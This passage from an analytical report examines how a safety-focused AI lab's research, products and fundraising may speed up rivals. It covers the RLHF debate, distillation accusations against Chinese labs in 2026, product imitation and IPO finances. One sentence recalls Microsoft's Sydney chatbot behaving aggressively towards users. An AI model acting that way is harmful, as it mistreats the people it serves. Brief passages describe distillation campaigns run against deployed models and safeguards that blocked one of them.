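The exact proportions are not settled. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of DeepMind's data, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Developers have also moved away from 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies with many customers now train smaller models on much more data.

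### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some research intended to make AI safer has also made it more useful. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017.

In RLHF, a person compares two outputs from a model and chooses the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each output a score. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

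e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, a person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, then trains the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. The developer doesn't need a written definition of a good answer as long as people can recognise one.

Christiano wanted to make this basic method work so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot easily judge. His team at OpenAI then applied it to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Its use in ChatGPT raised the question of whether safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots.

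### Christiano's estimate and the replies

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, others would have had more reason to develop it anyway.

He later added a footnote with a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). The combined effect of everyone who worked on RLHF would be larger.

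Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, where the post appeared, disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, at least half of it due to RLHF. He added that, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out.

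Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained on good sample conversations would have had a similar effect, and that GPT-4 would have made people aware of the improvement anyway.

Once Habryka and Christiano agreed on what counted as AI investment, their estimates were closer than their first comments suggested. Habryka put total investment at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is four to eight weeks by Habryka's estimate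 and perhaps only days by Christiano's.

Both men were guessing about when someone would first build powerful AI, and a single rival could be sped up by more or less than they estimated. Most of the effect they discussed came from ChatGPT as a demonstration rather than from rivals reading a paper on RLHF.

Two comparisons offer evidence on whether RLHF made the difference. The first is between two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained to imitate outputs that people rated highly, and the later text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the later model was a real but modest improvement, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well. The second comparison involves Sydney, the version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. Habryka took Sydney as evidence that chatbots need RLHF, relying on a guess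 by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had not used it. Christiano's side could plausibly reply that Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly, since it often repeated itself, unlike earlier models without RLHF.

A commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and does more to prevent bad ones. If so, average performance is the wrong measure. Google had delayed its chatbot partly to protect its reputation, and a company in that position would value a method that prevents embarrassing answers more than a small gain in quality.

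Other commenters argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner, so both the harm and the benefit have to be measured. Publishing RLHF early gave safety researchers more time to study its weaknesses, and it gave rivals a method to use once they wanted a chatbot. Christiano considered it a more serious criticism that safety-minded researchers had helped to train large language models.

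### Interpretability research and model design

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Their findings can also help rivals, because someone who knows which part of a model does something useful can try to build that part more cheaply.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mrs". The researchers argued that this mechanism explains much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

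Later that year, researchers mostly at Stanford used a similar task to test state-space models, an alternative to the Transformer that needs less computation on long texts. Existing versions did badly, so they designed a new one, H3, to do better. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao also tested their state-space design, Mamba, on an induction task and cited Olsson's paper.

In both cases the interpretability work supplied a quick test, not the design itself. State-space models had their own long history, and researchers had used similar memory tests before Anthropic existed. A good test can still save weeks of training models that won't work. But these citations don't show that any frontier developer reached a capability sooner, and the effect was probably much smaller than that of the scaling laws.

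### What OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI's secrecy began before GPT-3. In February 2020, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* summarised an investigation by Hao, who had found a gap between the company's public ideals and its private conduct. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, the company was keeping some projects quiet, making staff sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to speak to the press. Yet it was still fairly open about its results, and published both the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper that year.

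That changed over the next few years. In an interview for IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, Hao said that outsiders could no longer see OpenAI's data sets, and the article adds that details of its training methods became increasingly hard to find. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Rethink Priorities had estimated a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would on average become more closed about their language models, and at least OpenAI did.

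OpenAI's GPT-4 report omitted almost everything a rival would need to copy the model, but it included a forecast of the returns to scaling and confirmed that scaling laws had continued to work up to GPT-4's size. Rethink Priorities argues that a lack of confidence in scaling was the main thing holding back DeepMind and Google in 2020. If so, a report like this could still speed up a hesitant rival.

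OpenAI did much the same with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In September 2024 it published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method for training its own reasoning model, R1. This suggests that keeping the method secret protected OpenAI's lead for only a few months. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, however, so the timing does not show how much o1 influenced R1.

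### What Anthropic's policy allows

Anthropic's 2023 policy is generally not to publish capabilities research, including work that makes language models more efficient. Under that policy, the company would presumably not have published the scaling laws that its founders worked out at OpenAI.

The policy has a large exception for what Anthropic calls "alignment capabilities", which it does publish. These include RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for reducing the need for human feedback. Anthropic accepts that such methods are often economically valuable, but argues that later safety research depended on RLHF and that other developers may invest more in safety if they see that it improves their products. The exception therefore covers the sort of research that Christiano and Habryka were arguing about, which a rival could use to build a better chatbot.

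Anthropic also promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, even without publishing the research behind them. Its 2026 figures on how much of its research Claude carries out fit the rule on methods better than this promise, because they show competitors a result without explaining how to train such a model. The 2023 policy contains little guidance on when the public benefit of such figures outweighs the encouragement to rivals.

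## Copying a model or product once it is on sale

Anthropic can keep its methods secret, but anyone who can use Claude can learn from it. A rival can train on the model's answers or copy the design of the product around it. The rival may also be able to guess how Anthropic trained the model by looking at what it can do.

### How a model's answers become training data

In distillation, a developer gives a strong model, the teacher, many tasks and saves its answers. The developer discards the poor answers and trains its own model, the student, to give a high probability to each token in the rest. This is ordinary next-token training with the teacher's answers in place of web text. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use those grades as rewards, much as in RLHF but without human judges.

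Distillation mainly saves a developer the work of finding good examples to train on. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of programming task once in 100 attempts. Its developer has to run it about 100 times to get one correct solution, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time produces one about every two attempts. Once the student succeeds 40% of the time, it needs only about 2.5 attempts by itself, so the teacher saves very little. Distillation therefore helps a developer that is far behind much more than one that has nearly caught up.

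Student models also tend to stay behind their teachers because customers usually see only the words a model chose, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes, and by the time it is ready, the teacher's owner may have a better model. But a developer can keep improving a student with its own reinforcement learning, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overstated the problem when he claimed, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), that Chinese companies that distil American models can never get ahead.

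### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. In June, it accused Alibaba too, in a letter to US senators summarised in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, it named more companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

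On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The figures for that case come from TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. In the table, an exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Accuser and month | Accused | Period | Exchanges claimed | Accounts claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | – | 150,000+ | About 24,000 for all three companies |
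| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | – | 3.4 million+ | (as above) |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | – | 13 million+ | (as above) |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | April–June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May–July | 151 million+ | 3,500+ at the peak |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May–July | 23 million+ | 5,380 in one group |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million+ | – |
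| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million+ | 273 over ten days |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000+ | 1,500+ |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot | 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000+, out of 15,000+ in all |

The two claims about Alibaba cover overlapping months, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Many exchanges also never became training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research on model design, so Claude was speeding up a rival through engineering work rather than distillation.

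Even the largest campaign yielded little data compared with what pre-training uses. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), they would total about 750 billion tokens. Alibaba trained an earlier model, Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Copied answers mainly improve a model that its developer has already paid to train.

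### How the accused replied

The companies have said little. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not answer a Chinese newspaper's request for comment in June.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied in September that the claims were baseless and that distillation was a neutral technique. It added that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale”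 AI Distillation* (2026). If so, copying has sped up some American developers too.

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied more specifically that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is too little time to train a frontier model from scratch, but developers usually distil late in training, when the expensive part is over. *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) also reports that the US government had withdrawn Fable 5 about a month before K3's launch, so it must have been available before 1 July. And Anthropic's own accusation concerns its older Opus models, which Moonshot was allegedly using by May.

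OpenAI's dates are a bigger problem for the claim that copying produced K3. The suspicious activity began on a small scale on 1 July, and the 16,000 requests came more than a week after K3's launch, so those requests could only have helped a later model or a later version of K3.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its figures, because it supports limits on chip exports to China. It used the February accusations to argue that Chinese progress did not show that those limits had failed.

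### How much the students gained

K3's writing is independent evidence that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether several models could name the developer of the model that had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified most texts from two earlier Kimi models, but attributed nearly every text by K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Since it recognised the earlier Kimi models, it was probably not attributing texts to Claude by default. However, a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's style without gaining much of its ability.

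Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figure. The NSA, CISA and FBI assert that the Chinese companies shortened their development times significantly. Neither claim is specific enough to estimate how many months, if any, the companies saved.

K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in mathematics and in a British test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). That might mean Moonshot copied the most visible skills, or only that it concentrated on coding. K3 also came first on one ranking of how well models build web interfaces, ahead of the models it had supposedly copied. Moonshot also says that its new design gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute.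 If that is even half true, part of K3's progress was Moonshot's own work.

Anthropic contributes less to rivals' progress than distillation as a whole does, because a rival that can't copy Claude can copy another model. Zhipu reportedly gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of Anthropic's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Google has reported a distillation campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

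New releases quickly reach rivals that copy models. Anthropic found that when it launched a model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. But the release would help MiniMax only to the extent that the new model was better than the best one it could already use.

### Claude Code and its imitators

Product designs are easier to copy than models. On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the command line, the text window where programmers type commands. The user describes a change in plain English, and the agent edits the files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, 51 days later, on 16 April. Google followed with Gemini CLI on 25 June, 121 days after Claude Code.

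Neither company needed Anthropic to give it the idea of a coding agent. The programmer Paul Gauthier released Aider, an open-source coding assistant for the command line, in 2023. The start-up Cognition showed its coding agent Devin in March 2024, and Google announced an agent called Jules that December. OpenAI may well have started on Codex CLI before it saw Claude Code. Anthropic's product probably had less influence on whether its rivals built coding agents than on what form the tools took and how much priority they got.

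The imitations also remained worse than the original long after they appeared. Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with first getting right the combination of a model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They call Codex "comparatively crude" at the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, seven months after Codex CLI appeared. A rival could see the command-line design at once, but it still had to train a model that could work reliably for long periods.

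### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic invited its rivals to copy the Model Context Protocol, which it released as an open standard in November 2024. The protocol is a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Connecting 5 AI products to 20 tools takes 100 separate connectors without a common format but only 25 implementations with one, because each product and each tool needs to support the format only once.

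OpenAI announced its support for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol in March 2025, and Google did so in April. Both could then use connectors that other companies had written for Claude. Anthropic gained too, because more companies had a reason to write connectors.

OpenAI had been working on the same problem since at least March 2023, when it introduced plugins for ChatGPT, and that June it added a way for its models to call outside software. Microsoft had solved a similar problem for programming tools in 2016, with a standard way to connect code editors to software that analyzes code in each programming language. Without Anthropic, the industry would probably have settled on another format, perhaps after a year or so of incompatible ones. The protocol made rivals' products more useful sooner but did little to make the underlying models more capable.

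### Guessing a method from what a model can do

In March 2022 OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 to insert text into the middle of a document. It was puzzling how the model could take account of the text after the insertion, because a GPT model writes from left to right and sees only what comes before the next word.

The pseudonymous researcher Janus guessed how OpenAI could train a model to fill in the middle of a document. OpenAI could cut each training document into three parts and move the middle to the end, with a marker showing where it belonged. The model would learn to write the middle after reading the beginning and the ending, while still working from left to right. OpenAI could get a vast amount of training data just by rearranging documents it already had. The company published a method of this kind in July 2022.

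A visible feature encourages rivals, as any demonstration does, and also helps them work out how to build it. Suppose a team has five ideas, only one of which is right, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing one at a time, the team needs three tests on average, or six weeks. If the product's speed and price rule out three of the wrong ideas, the average falls to three weeks.

OpenAI's feature probably saved rivals little time, because in 2020 Stanford researchers had published a similar way to train models to fill in blanks. Outsiders can also guess a simple rearrangement of data much more easily than the details of a large training run. In 2024 a group including Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind used the answers that some of OpenAI's models gave customers to work out the models' exact width and the weights of their final layer, but almost all of each model remained unknown.

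### How far open-weight models trail

Many of the companies accused of copying release open-weight models, so how far these trail the best closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly followers catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Kimi K3.

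Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period, using their own average of several benchmarks. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the next period they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. The fall from 8.5 months to six is 29%, which is less than the halving with each period that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

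Benchmarks may also make the followers look closer than they are. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on this average, but SemiAnalysis's own staff preferred Fable for daily work. Release dates can also hide part of the gap. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training the model behind Fable about 114 days before releasing it. A rival that matched Fable six months after its release, and released its own model as soon as it was trained, would be almost ten months behind.

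The gap alone does not show how much copying helped. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind. It would be nine months behind if it could not distil any American model, and six and a half months behind if it could distil every model except Claude. Distillation has then sped it up by three months, but distilling Claude accounts for only half a month of that. All three figures are invented, and outsiders could measure only the first.

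The followers would be catching up somewhat anyway. They learn from published papers and one another's open models, raise more money, and make discoveries of their own. Meta closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a model of 405 billion parameters, which took enormous compute. Since the developers accused of copying Claude could also copy GPT and Gemini, Claude has probably sped them up by weeks, or a few months at most. OpenAI and Google had little to gain from distilling Claude because they had comparable models of their own to learn from.

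## Fundraising and valuations as signals to investors

A rival that has learned from a safety-focused lab's papers and products still needs billions of dollars for chips. Unless it can pay for them from profits, it has to raise the money from investors. The safety-focused lab often raises money from the same investors, which affects both how much they have left and how much they want to invest in AI.

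### Two opposite effects of a funding round

When a lab raises a large sum, some of it is money that would otherwise have gone to the lab's rivals. This is diverted capital. Other investors also see the price that the lab's shares fetched, and may conclude that the whole field is worth funding. This is the signal effect. Together they give

rivals' change in capital = signal effect − diverted capital

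Diverted capital is the size of the round multiplied by the share of it that rivals would otherwise have received. The signal effect is the amount rivals would have raised without the round, multiplied by the percentage by which the round increases that amount.

This example uses a $30 billion round and invented figures for everything else. If 40% of the money would have gone to rivals, the round diverts $12 billion from them. If rivals would have raised $150 billion over the next year, the round's signal to investors must increase that by 8% for them to break even. With a 5% increase, they gain $7.5 billion from the signal but end up with $4.5 billion less overall. With a 10% increase, they end up with $3 billion more.

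The 40% depends heavily on who is investing. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, led Anthropic's first round in 2021. According to Dominguez (2026), the $580 million second round was led by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also gave money to AI safety. Probably neither would have given the same money to an ordinary AI company, so those rounds diverted little money from other AI companies. Later rounds drew on large investment funds that could easily have bought shares in OpenAI instead.

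### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its backers had committed $1 billion. According to emails the company published in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk, cofounders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

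OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about 14% of the $1 billion pledged in 2015. The announcement of the pledge therefore served mostly as a signal to investors, since there was very little capital to divert. But OpenAI's main rivals at the time paid for AI research from their own profits, so they did not depend on investors who might have responded to that signal. The pledge may have mattered more for OpenAI's recruiting.

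Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, up to $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, and $122 billion at $852 billion in March 2026.

### Anthropic's rounds and its revenue

Anthropic's valuation rose more than 300-fold between early 2023 and November 2026. The table sets the main rounds beside the company's revenue.

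| Date | Raised | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | – | None | – |
| April 2022 | $580 million | – | None | – |
| Early 2023 | $300 million sought | $4.1 billion | $41 million | 100 |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 44 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $4.5 billion | 41 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
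| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $107.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The revenue figures are rough. The 2023 figure covers the whole year, those for 2025 and February 2026 are annualised figures from Big Technology and Dominguez, and the last two are one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The figures for the September 2025 round come from Newcomer, and those for the May 2026 round come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), which noted that Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's for the first time.

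From March 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold while its revenue rose about 48-fold, so investors ended up paying about half as much for each dollar of revenue. Other investors could therefore learn little from the rising valuation that they couldn't have worked out from the company's sales. They could learn more from a valuation when there were no sales to explain it, as in 2022 and early 2023, but Anthropic was then raising hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

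The headline sums for Anthropic's funding rounds count some money twice. *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (The Tech Portal, December 2025) reported that Microsoft and Nvidia were expected to invest more than $15 billion, and part of that went into the February round. According to Make Tech Easier, the $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised.

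### The stock-market listing

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. A group including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

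Anthropic's listing was the largest on record, ahead of the June listing in which SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Not all the buyers had been potential investors in OpenAI. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for the public (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and few of these people could have bought into a private round. Some may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's.

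The annual accounts in the prospectus are more reliable than the leaked figures of earlier years. The table uses the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| Year | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $42.0 billion |

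Most of Anthropic's net loss for 2025 came from the rise in its valuation. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could take shares instead of repayment. As its shares became more valuable, so did that right, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the 2025 charge at $34.3 billion. The operating loss excludes this charge, so it better shows how far Anthropic's spending exceeded its income.

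Anthropic had spent surprisingly little of what it raised. By 30 June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $112.4 billion in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Any of that money that would otherwise have gone to a rival was unavailable to that rival, even though Anthropic had not yet used most of the total to buy chips.

### Safe Superintelligence's price without a product

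Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, is the clearest case of a valuation based on belief. In September 2024, three months after its launch, it had about ten employees and raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product or revenue in either round, so investors were paying for Sutskever's reputation and the chance that a small team would make a breakthrough.

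These rounds diverted at most $3 billion from rivals, far less than the $40 billion round OpenAI announced in March 2025. They may have had a larger effect as a signal to other well-known researchers that it was possible to raise billions before building anything. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025. However, Murati was already well known and might have raised as much without Sutskever's example.

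### The pitch document of 2023

Anthropic's most criticised statement to investors comes from a document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, when the company was seeking $300 million. According to AIwire (2023), Anthropic wrote that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

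The two predictions would affect rivals differently. If AI can automate much of the economy, every capable developer is worth more, so an investor who believes this has a reason to fund Anthropic's competitors too. An investor who believes that early leaders will be impossible to catch should fund only the few front-runners, and do so immediately. That would help OpenAI raise money sooner but make fundraising harder for a company founded in 2027.

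The LessWrong post *Anthropic is raising even more funds and the pitch deck seems scary* quoted another passage from the deck, in which Anthropic estimated that its next frontier model would need about 10^25 operations to train. TechCrunch exaggerated when it called this several orders of magnitude more than the largest existing models. Google's PaLM had taken about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in 2022, estimated at six per parameter per training token. That is a quarter as much, so the figure would not have surprised anyone at Google.

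Critics also saw a conflict with Anthropic's stated wish not to speed up the field. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic meant to stay ahead of new entrants and only keep pace with OpenAI. That would fit its policy but is hard to reconcile with the word "anyone".

The prediction looks wrong so far. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, by the spring of 2026 the lead had passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic, and OpenAI was quickly closing the gap in coding. But Anthropic was predicting what would happen after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it could still prove right.

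### How investors received later forecasts

Anthropic made similar claims in its prospectus, where Mint reports that it valued the world's knowledge work at about $40 trillion a year and effectively presented this as its market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets using AI to build better AI ("closing the loop") as the core of the business plan. He says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. An investor who accepts that argument would want OpenAI and Google to automate their research too.

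But investors seem to have responded more to Anthropic's finances than to the forecasts. Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September, and in early October people were still discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. The figure fell to about $1.5 trillion within roughly a week of Anthropic disclosing some financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. AI shares were also falling, so the details may not explain the whole drop.

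Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that these forecasts were sincere, because the company also made them to people who were not going to invest. Amodei told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to prepare for very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. A company that only wanted to raise its share price would have had little reason to draw regulators' attention to the dangers of its product. Amodei has also sometimes questioned the market's optimism, telling Fortune that rivals' announcements of huge spending were "kind of frothy".

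If the forecasts were sincere, Anthropic did not mislead its investors. Sincere forecasts can still bring money to rivals. A public warning to a government that powerful AI is two years away also reaches investors deciding whether to fund its development.

### What happened to rivals' funding

OpenAI followed each of Anthropic's rounds in early 2025 and early 2026 with a much larger one. It announced its $40 billion round in the same month as Anthropic's $3.5 billion round, and closed its $122 billion round the month after Anthropic's $30 billion round. After Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, OpenAI filed for a listing in June and set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

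The order of these events is poor evidence of a signal, because investors negotiate rounds of this size for months. OpenAI was already in talks about both of its rounds before Anthropic closed the preceding ones. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target is better evidence, because investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion by the time OpenAI sought that valuation, which was 64% higher than its own in March. However, OpenAI's growth would also have been a reason to ask for more.

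By headline figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised about $57 billion in 2025 and more than $320 billion from January to November 2026. Even allowing for double counting, the total rose several-fold, so investors were not just moving money from one company to the other. Some of the extra money might otherwise have gone to smaller AI start-ups or other industries, so these totals don't show how much total investment in AI grew.

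### Investors who hold several labs

In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI evidently thought that investors' money or attention could go to a rival instead.

By 2026 many investors held shares in both OpenAI and a younger rival. Stephan (2026), in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*, lists six firms that might join OpenAI's latest round: MGX, Coatue, Founders Fund, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. The first three had helped lead Anthropic's February round, and Sequoia had helped lead its May round. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had also backed Safe Superintelligence in 2024. So at least four of the six held shares in Anthropic, and at least five held shares in Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence.

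Shared ownership could strengthen either effect. A fund with $2 billion set aside for frontier AI has to give OpenAI less if it gives Anthropic more. A fund that has made a large profit on Anthropic can point to that profit when raising a bigger fund, then invest in both companies. One investor in both told Axios that the bigger worry would be a single dominant lab, since customers want to compare prices and switch suppliers. Such an investor has a reason to keep Anthropic's rivals in business.

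### OpenAI's stalled round

The best evidence of diverted capital comes from the weeks around Anthropic's listing. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, and on 1 December the Financial Times reported that it was still struggling to complete the round. An investor in both companies told the newspaper that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," as Landymore (2026) relayed in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

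But OpenAI had other problems. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek account of the same report. Landymore adds that investors disliked OpenAI's opaque finances, and that in September the company had put its annualised revenue almost $20 billion lower than the month before. Worries about AI spending were also pulling down the shares of Google, Meta and Nvidia.

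*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already falling short in its fundraising on 2 November, more than two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Anthropic's listing may still have drawn money away from OpenAI, because investors had known for months that a very large listing was coming and some may have been saving money for it.

OpenAI's fundraising shortfall puts a ceiling on what it lost to Anthropic. Shortly before the listing, CoinGape's *OpenAI Secures $15B Funding at $1.25T Valuation Amid Anthropic IPO Buzz*, relaying CNBC, reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. That left it $15 billion short of its original target. If Anthropic's $107.3 billion caused the entire shortfall, OpenAI lost 14 cents for every dollar Anthropic raised. If OpenAI had raised nothing, the figure would be 28 cents. The true figure is probably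 well below 14 cents, given OpenAI's other problems.

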